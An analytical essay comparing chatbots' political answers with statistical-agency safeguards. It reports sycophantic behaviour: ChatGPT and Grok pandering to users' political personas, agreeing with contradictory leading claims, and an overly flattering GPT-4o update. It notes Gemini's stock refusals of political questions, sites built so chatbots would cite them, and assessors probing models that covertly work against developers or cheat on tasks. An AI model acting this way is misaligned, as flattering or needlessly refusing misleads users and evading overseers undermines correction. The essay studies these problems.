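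Even a small difference between what a source tells Democrats and what it tells Republicans matters if people want to use it to settle arguments. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics told Democrats that unemployment was 4.3% and Republicans that it was 4.2%, the difference would be well within the margin of error, but neither side would accept the other's number once people found out. ChatGPT's answers to two people already differ by chance, which is a nuisance, but these random differences don't favour each person's own party.

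The Princeton results are less worrying in one respect, because two voters who followed the links in their answers would probably read similar pages. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasized. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, although the Algorithms+Elections Project notes that memory-on answers cited government websites slightly less often. Memory can also make an individual answer more balanced. For an Ohio Republican worried about medicine prices, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0. If ChatGPT leans left by default, as several tests have found, memory may bring Republicans' answers closer to the centre while moving Democrats' answers further from it.

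Chatbots' answers can depend on the user even without memory. *AI Pandering* (2026) describes ChatGPT and Grok both adapting to AI-simulated users who took on political personas without stating their ideology. The wording of a single question can also change the answer. According to *Introducing NewsBench*, by the start-up Forum AI, ChatGPT agreed when told that voter ID laws protect democracy and also when told that they threaten it.

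Language made a much bigger difference to quality. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put the same questions about voting to six models in English and Spanish. They judged 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones accurate and complete. Most of the gap came from Spanish answers that left out a deadline, an exception or another detail voters would need.

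### Partisan sites posing as local news

When NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability, it put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*. The *Beacon* looks like a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories were about McCann. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that nobody knows who runs it.

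The *Beacon* belongs to a network of 37 sites that mostly promote Democrats, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). All 37 were set up on September 15, and all but one were registered within eight minutes. The sites explicitly allow AI companies' web crawlers, and many of their articles are written as questions and answers, a format that is easy for chatbots to quote. The Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee denied involvement.

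NPR asked ChatGPT and Gemini 37 questions about races that the network of sites covered. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven questions. The sites did not appear on the first page of Google's search results. Google said it had detected a policy violation and acted on it. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT cites a range of sources so that people can make their own judgments. NPR then asked the McCann question five more times, and ChatGPT cited the *Beacon* every time.

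NewsGuard, the company that rates news sites, found that chatbots cited partisan sites on both the left and the right when answering election questions. Its analysts asked seven chatbots questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites, and published the results in Politico. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and that only one answer said a site was partisan. In about one answer in 13, a partisan site was the only source named in the text. The questions concerned sites that NewsGuard had already identified, so a typical election question would probably produce fewer such citations.

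NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that displays its source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. Its choice of sites and questions therefore deserves close scrutiny, but anyone can easily check whether an answer links to a particular site.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more often in that period, so the gap may not come from a preference in the models. If so, conservatives could narrow it by publishing more, but that would do little to help voters. Both sides were already publishing such sites in Alaska's Senate race, where American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent* and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*.

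The cited pages may well be accurate. NPR noted that most of the sites in the *Beacon*'s network are openly partisan and link to sources such as congressional voting records. But a voter who sees a newspaper's name in a chatbot's answer can't tell that somebody created the paper to promote one candidate. The complaint is also hard to dismiss as partisan. *ChatGPT Caught Citing Fake News Sites Boosting Democrats* (Smith, 2026), published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, relied on NPR's reporting and got the story largely right.

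A party can't add its own data to the jobs figures this way, because BLS chooses which employers to survey, but anyone can add pages to the open web that a chatbot searches. The risk is probably greatest when few other sources cover the subject, as with a little-known House candidate. De la Fuente and colleagues saw no tendency to cite partisan sources in answers about voting procedures, and 60% of the citations went to government sites. They ran their test in June, before the *Beacon* existed, but the result may also reflect how much election offices publish about deadlines and ID rules. By the same reasoning, a fake newspaper would struggle to crowd out the official unemployment rate.

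### Foreign propaganda

Chatbots did better against false stories from foreign governments. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. In July, they asked six chatbots two questions about each story, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled, every chatbot pointed out the mistake.

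On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. NPR used a fairly strict standard and counted muddled answers as failures. For example, Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers to a French magazine that had never published it, and raised doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Chatbots did better than ordinary search results on a looser measure, which was whether the user saw any challenge to the false story. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, which is unfortunate because many more people read those summaries than ask a chatbot about politics. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context.

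The chatbots resisted Kremlin propaganda but not the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, but the tests measured different things. NPR's foreign propaganda test checked whether a chatbot rejected a false claim, which it can often do by finding a fact-check. An article praising McCann's plan for affordability may contain nothing to refute. To handle it well, the chatbot would have to identify who published it and why, and tell the user.

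### Wrong answers about elections

In May 2026, Forum AI published the largest of the accuracy tests, based on 12,542 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Forum AI graded the answers with AI judges, which it had adjusted until they agreed with a bipartisan group of experts 86% of the time. The Star reported that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Some errors in the wider test were serious. For example, Gemini told a user that health insurance premiums in Arkansas were rising by at least 65%, when the approved average increase was about 22%.

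Forum AI reported that 90% of election answers failed on accuracy, bias or sources. At most 36% of answers had a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or sourcing. These failures deserve attention, but the 90% figure does not mean that chatbots get election facts wrong 90% of the time. Anthropic said it would welcome reviewing the data and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies did not comment.

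In a test for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, seven chatbots answered questions about voting logistics, such as where and when to vote. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that 14% of the answers from October were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

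These tests seem to disagree wildly about how often chatbots are wrong:

| Test | Questions | What counted as a failure | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum AI, May | Elections | Factual error, bias or poor source | 90% |
| Forum AI, May | Elections | Factual error | 36% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting procedures (English) | Wrong, outdated or incomplete | 29% |
| De la Fuente and colleagues, June | Voting procedures (English) | Wrong or outdated | 12% |
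| Innovating for the Public Good, October | Voting logistics | Wrong or outdated | 14% |

Much of the disagreement between tests comes from how they defined failure. In the two tests that counted wrong or outdated answers about voting, the failure rates were 12% and 14%, even though the tests were run four months apart with different questions and chatbots.

Answer length probably matters too. Suppose each statement a chatbot makes has a 2% chance of being wrong. An answer with five statements then has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with twenty has about a 33% chance. A broad question about the midterms invites a longer answer than a question about a registration deadline, so the chatbot will look less accurate on the broad question even if each statement is equally likely to be correct.

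Researchers also choose how hard to make the test. De la Fuente and colleagues picked ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were in dispute. All the models they tested gave outdated information about Pennsylvania's mail ballots in at least one language, because they did not account for a 2025 court ruling that a wrong date on the envelope can't by itself disqualify a ballot. NewsGuard says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that it deliberately includes leading questions and that repeating a test weeks later will probably give different results.

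Some differences between chatbots do appear in more than one test, but doing well on facts didn't mean avoiding partisan sources:

| Chatbot | Cited a partisan site (NewsGuard) | Factual error in news answers (Forum AI) | Accurate and complete on voting (de la Fuente and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 71% | 9% | 89% |
| Gemini | 42% | 25% | 84% |
| Claude | 50% | 41% | 64% |
| Grok | 29% | 43% | 66% |

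ChatGPT was the most accurate of the four in both accuracy tests but cited partisan sites most often. Grok cited them least but made the most errors in Forum AI's test, so a voter who wants one reliable chatbot can't choose it from any single column. The NewsGuard figures apparently rest on 24 answers per chatbot, so each answer is worth about four percentage points, but the gap between ChatGPT and Grok is too large to dismiss.

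De la Fuente and colleagues also asked a separate set of leading questions about disputed claims, such as non-citizens voting or fraud with mail-in ballots. The models refuted the claims in 91% of their English answers and affirmed them in 1%. Gemini and Meta's Muse Spark were vaguer than the others, giving ambiguous answers 18% and 22% of the time. Most of these claims are more popular on the right, so the result can't show whether chatbots are equally firm with false election claims that are popular on the left. The researchers also asked each question only once, whereas a real user who disliked the answer could have argued.

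### Corrections that users don't see

AI companies tend to correct individual answers after a journalist points out the errors. When NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's AI summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped producing summaries for them, and Google said it had updated some of its responses. Those fixes help people who ask later, but a voter who had already read the wrong deadline in October would not hear about the correction, and might not find out until poll workers turned them away. By contrast, when the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises a jobs figure, everyone who saw the old one can find the new one in a later report.

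## Which agency safeguards AI companies have adopted

Statistical agencies have several safeguards besides scheduled corrections, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have some counterpart to most of them. The companies have gone furthest in publishing rules for how their models should behave. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies, but those assessors are looking for dangerous AI behaviour, not political slant or wrong answers about politics.

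| Safeguard | At a statistical agency | Closest practice at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Instructions detailed enough to check a figure | Documents on how a model should behave |
| Announced changes and revisions | Advance notice and scheduled corrections | Release notes |
| Stated uncertainty | A margin of error | Cautious wording in some answers |
| Traceable sources | Named surveys and records | Links, when the model searches the web |
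| Narrow remit | Figures without policy advice | Neutrality on disputed values, and some refusals |
| Protection from owners and governments | Legal independence, of varying strength | A trust or a controlling nonprofit at two companies |
| Outside audit | An auditor or regulator | Assessors working inside two companies |
| Independent rivals | Private indexes, as in Argentina | Competing chatbots |

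### Published methods

OpenAI's Model Spec, a long public document, describes how its models should behave, and Anthropic's constitution does the same for Claude. Google has shorter guidelines for its Gemini app, and xAI's nearest equivalent is Grok's published system prompts. To apply its constitution's principle of political balance, Anthropic rewards Claude during training for answers that reflect chosen values and traits. It then repeats the instructions on neutrality in the system prompt for every conversation on Claude.ai.

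These documents state aims, whereas an agency's methods give steps to follow. Anyone who applied the BLS's methods to the same employer replies would get roughly the same jobs figure. Nobody can reproduce a model's answers from its constitution this way, because they also depend on the model's training text and on how graders rated its earlier attempts, most of which companies keep private. Two companies could adopt the Model Spec word for word and still produce chatbots that disagree about whether a tariff raised prices.

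A published rule is useful because critics can hold a company to it. GPT-5.5 endorsed abolishing the electoral college in the Washington Post's test, and critics can call that a fault by OpenAI's own standard of objectivity. Rodgers cites an argument that a public promise to behave well puts pressure on whoever made it because breaking it is embarrassing. The pressure is weaker if outsiders can't tell whether the company has broken its promise.

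### Notice of changes and corrections

The companies publish notes about new versions, and developers can often request a particular dated model, but people who use the ordinary app get whichever version the company is running that day. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI later admitted it hadn't announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and promised to announce even subtle changes in future.

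The BLS must announce a new method at least three reports ahead. Chatbot release notes usually appear with the new version and describe what it can do, not which of its political answers have changed. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that a company's updates can change both the quality of a model's answers and how well its confidence matches its accuracy. A test from March may therefore reveal little about the model people use in April. A company could put the same few hundred questions on contested facts to the old and new versions and publish every answer that changed. Agencies similarly publish an old and a new index side by side for a year.

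None of the four companies seems to correct answers it has already given. They could in principle, since many users have conversations saved in their accounts. But to find everyone who received a wrong voter registration deadline, a company would have to search people's political conversations, which many would dislike more than the error. A public list of known errors would avoid this problem, but few of the people affected would read it.

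### Stated uncertainty

A chatbot's nearest equivalent to a margin of error is calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a well-calibrated model assigns 80% probability to each of 100 claims, about 80 of them are true.

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, tested something close to this with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a Chinese model, Qwen3.6 Flash. They gave each model a passage on what a German or Dutch party wanted before the 2025 elections and asked for the party's position on that issue. In some runs they removed the passage, made it vague or added a conflicting one from an opposing party. Three other models then graded the answers for accuracy, impartiality and calibration. These are the average scores for the German election:

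| Evidence given to the model | Score |
|---|---|
| Clear | 97% |
| Missing | 86% |
| Vague | 85% |
| Contradictory | 80% |

The models scored 98% for impartiality and 85% for calibration, so overconfidence was a bigger problem than partisanship. When the evidence was vague, they said so only 61% of the time. When it was contradictory, GPT and Qwen often adopted whichever passage came first, though only in the German test. The same habit would cause trouble with a jobs report whose employer survey shows a gain and whose household survey shows a loss. A chatbot that confidently reported only the gain could still sound neutral, and it would pass most tests of slant.

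The faults also affected some parties more than others. The average gap between the best-served and worst-served party was about 5 percentage points for GPT, 8 for Claude and 12 for Qwen. The models toned down the language of some parties, particularly the far-right AfD and the left-wing Die Linke. When Peters and colleagues replaced the parties' names with labels such as "Party A", the AfD's score on this measure improved most. An AfD supporter who felt that a chatbot had watered down the party's position might be right.

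When given no evidence, GPT always declined to answer. Claude usually noted that the evidence was missing but answered from memory, and 93% of those answers matched the party's real position. Peters and colleagues count this as a failure. I think many users would prefer the answer if they knew that it came from memory and how often such answers are right. But no humans checked the grading, and a party's position is much easier to establish than the effect of immigration on wages.

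Asking a chatbot how sure it is may not help much. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were about as confident when wrong as when right. They rated some wrong answers as having close to a zero chance of being correct when a user had proposed them, but up to a 60% chance when the models had produced the answers themselves. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a much narrower test, the stated confidence of five of six models was not a useful sign of whether they had guessed right.

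Neither test was about politics. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) came closer by asking three older models for the probability of 568 events, many of them political or economic, whose outcomes were already known. The average gap between the stated probability and how often such events happened was about 8 percentage points for Claude, 12 for GPT-4o and 15 for Gemini. The models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, so the true gaps are probably larger. None of the four companies seems to publish figures like these for political facts.

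### Sources and official data

An agency names the survey or records behind each figure. Chatbots can link to web pages, but only if they search first. Grok named or linked a source in under a third of its fact-checks in early 2026. When Anthropic tested Claude with more than 600 prompts about the midterms, Opus 4.7 searched 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 searched 95% of the time. These figures don't measure whether Claude found a good page or reported it correctly.

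Better evidence can considerably improve a chatbot's verdicts. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on predicting how the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated thousands of claims. PolitiFact uses six labels, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". The models were scored by macro F1, which is the average of their F1 scores on the six labels. The F1 score for a label combines the share of claims the model gave that label that PolitiFact had rated the same way with the share of PolitiFact's claims under that label that the model identified. A perfect model scores 1, and one that guessed at random among six equally common labels would score about 0.17.

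Standard models working from memory scored between 0.1 and 0.3. Versions that reason at length before answering scored only 0.06 higher on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the Gemini models' scores because they almost never cited a page. When given summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model scored 0.90.

That last result is less impressive than it looks, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The software placed the right summary among the top six 98% of the time, so a model could do well by finding it and copying the label. Search gave GPT-4o a similar advantage, as 46% of its answers linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim. The low scores from memory also need context, since they come from models released in 2024 and early 2025 and penalize a model for calling a claim "False" when PolitiFact said "Pants on Fire", which few users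 would mind. DeVerna and colleagues do show that models can use a good fact-check when somebody has already written one, but a new claim, such as one about last week's jobs report, may not have one yet.

Curating evidence also shifts the political argument to who chooses the evidence. A Republican who distrusts PolitiFact gains little from a chatbot that repeats it faithfully. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that the sources GPT models found by searching leaned left, even without PolitiFact, though nearly 99% of them were rated "Generally Credible". The researchers measured a site's lean by which party's supporters had shared it on Twitter, so an accurate site that Republicans ignore would count as left-leaning.

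Official statistics may be a better foundation, since in some polls both parties trust them about equally. Google tried this in 2024 with DataGemma, which connected its Gemma models to Data Commons, a large collection of public statistics. In one version, the model wrote its own number and a database query, and the software put the official figure beside the model's number. In a test with 101 questions, the model's own numbers were right 5% to 17% of the time and the retrieved ones about 58%. In another version, the software fetched the data before the model answered, but it found relevant data for only about a quarter of the questions. The model quoted the numbers correctly about 99% of the time but drew wrong conclusions from them in 6% to 20% of cases. Newer models would probably do better on all of this, though a chatbot can still misinterpret a statistic it quotes correctly.

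### A narrow remit

A statistical agency reports inflation but does not set interest rates, which makes it easier for both parties to use the figure. AI companies imitate this by instructing their models not to take sides on disputed values. But chatbots also do work that no statistical agency would accept. Anthropic's election tests include 300 legitimate requests, such as writing campaign material, that Claude is supposed to fulfil. The same product can therefore tell a voter the inflation rate and write a candidate's leaflet about it. Few people would find the jobs report more credible if Bureau of Labor Statistics economists wrote equally good speeches for both parties.

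Google has at times limited its chatbot's role by having it refuse some questions. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) tested several chatbots on conspiracy theories, and the now outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash gave stock refusals to 36 of the questions, especially those on political topics. It was also the worst at countering false beliefs with facts. An agency declines to give opinions but still answers factual questions, whereas Gemini declined to do either.

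Anthropic has a better version of this safeguard for questions about how to vote. When a user asks about registration or polling places, Claude displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a nonpartisan service with up-to-date information. This works because somebody already maintains a reliable source on voting procedures, but there is no obvious equivalent for a question like whether immigration lowers wages.

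### Owners and governments

Two of the four companies have structures that limit shareholders' power. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust was designed so that trustees with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its board. Since a reorganization in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has controlled OpenAI's business and appointed its directors. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold most of the votes at its parent company, Alphabet, and Musk controls xAI.

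The trust and the foundation exist to protect each company's stated mission from investors who might put profit first. Neither seems to stop a chief executive from ordering staff to change how the model talks about tariffs. They also offer little protection from a government that is a large customer, since a board with a duty to keep the company healthy may agree to some changes in wording for a federal contract.

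Agencies are not always better protected than AI companies, as President Trump showed by dismissing Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics. But he had to do it in public, and the public knew of the dismissal and the reason for it within hours. If an AI company replaced the person who writes its model's political guidelines, users would probably never hear about it.

### Outside assessors

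Anthropic described its new arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and model design details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

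The first reports came out on November 5 and tested those terms. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR listed what was missing as well as it could. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR could therefore disagree with Anthropic in public, but readers couldn't see much of the evidence for either side.

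OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four assessors. The table shows what each one examines, based partly on the passages from OpenAI that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

| Assessor | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring meant to catch it |
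| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Internal tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training |

None of this work covers whether ChatGPT or Claude answers political questions accurately and fairly. Transluce comes closest, because a test for manipulation might include political persuasion, but it has not announced plans to test for that. Earlier outside testing had similar priorities. For GPT-5, OpenAI had outsiders examine autonomy, deception, laboratory biology and hacking. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risk of AI agents misbehaving inside the companies. xAI did not take part.

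OpenAI's assessors also have less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. OpenAI had to approve each Transluce staff member, and they get six weeks, starting in early December. They can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer stay, with six people for four months. But Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

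In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. The terms for assessors are at least better than in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve a post by METR (2026) about GPT-5.6 Sol.

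Another safeguard is evaluators' financial independence from the company. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is less clear. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and thinks its assignment looks like contract work. Britain's regulator also has a problem with independence, because it shares a board with the statistics office it regulates.

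In April, Anthropic announced an outside review of free expression and political conversations, which is the nearest thing to an audit of political answers. Anthropic didn't say at the time what internal material the reviewers can see or whether they can publish without its approval.

A full audit of political answers should be easier to publish than METR's work on research speed, because most of the evidence would be questions and answers that any user could reproduce and that contain no trade secrets. The auditor would need inside access mainly to see the instructions given to graders, unpublished prompts and any requests from executives to change an answer.

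### Rival chatbots

In Argentina, private price indexes exposed the official index as inaccurate because they used separately collected prices. Someone who doubts ChatGPT can similarly ask Claude or Gemini, but the second answer is weaker evidence than it seems if both models make the same mistakes.

Suppose that two chatbots are each right about 80% of true-or-false claims. The value of their agreement depends on how many of their errors they share:

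| Errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 68% | 94% |
| Half shared | 82% | 86% |
| All shared | 100% | 80% |

In the first row, both are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time. In the second row, both repeat the same false source on 10% of claims and make their other mistakes independently, so the second opinion raises the user's confidence only from 80% to 86%. In the last row, the second opinion adds nothing, although perfect agreement would look the most convincing.

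The best evidence on disputed political claims is consistent with more than one row of the table. Wack and Warren found that Perplexity agreed with 80% to 84% of Grok's clear verdicts, which is about the rate in the middle row. But two independent chatbots that were each right 90% of the time would also agree on 82% of claims, and they would be right almost every time they agreed. Grok and Perplexity matched less well on harder posts. Of the posts that Grok called partly true, Perplexity judged the central claim accurate in 100 of the 167 cases it could resolve.

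*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this ambiguity by looking only at questions that both models got wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong options and the models picked among them at random, they would match about 33% of the time. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would match more often than that. But the more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. As chatbots improve, they will make fewer mistakes, but a rival chatbot may be less likely to catch those that remain.

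Spiro reports a more dramatic result, a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and concludes that they act as "a single oracle with noise". I don't think the number supports this. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Every forecaster's error therefore contains the same outcome, which makes the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of all events happen and two people choose their forecasts at random, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, which is higher than the models' 0.77. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect without any shared cause.

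Even so, there are good reasons to expect different companies' models to share errors. The companies train them on much of the same public web, so a false claim that many sites repeat can reach all of them. Human graders may also have rewarded similar habits at each company, as Spiro suggests. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) found that four families of models misjudged the same features of the world's writing systems, and attributes this to the web text they share. Models can also pick up the same errors through web search, which may be why the Grok and Perplexity bots both confirmed the false story about Chinese cargo planes.

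If ChatGPT and Claude both put unemployment at 4.3%, they are probably both using the Bureau of Labor Statistics figure, so their agreement confirms what the agency published but not that it measured unemployment correctly. Disagreement between chatbots is more informative. When one rates a claim true and another rates it false, at least one of them is wrong or they have interpreted the claim differently, so the user has a good reason to open the sources.
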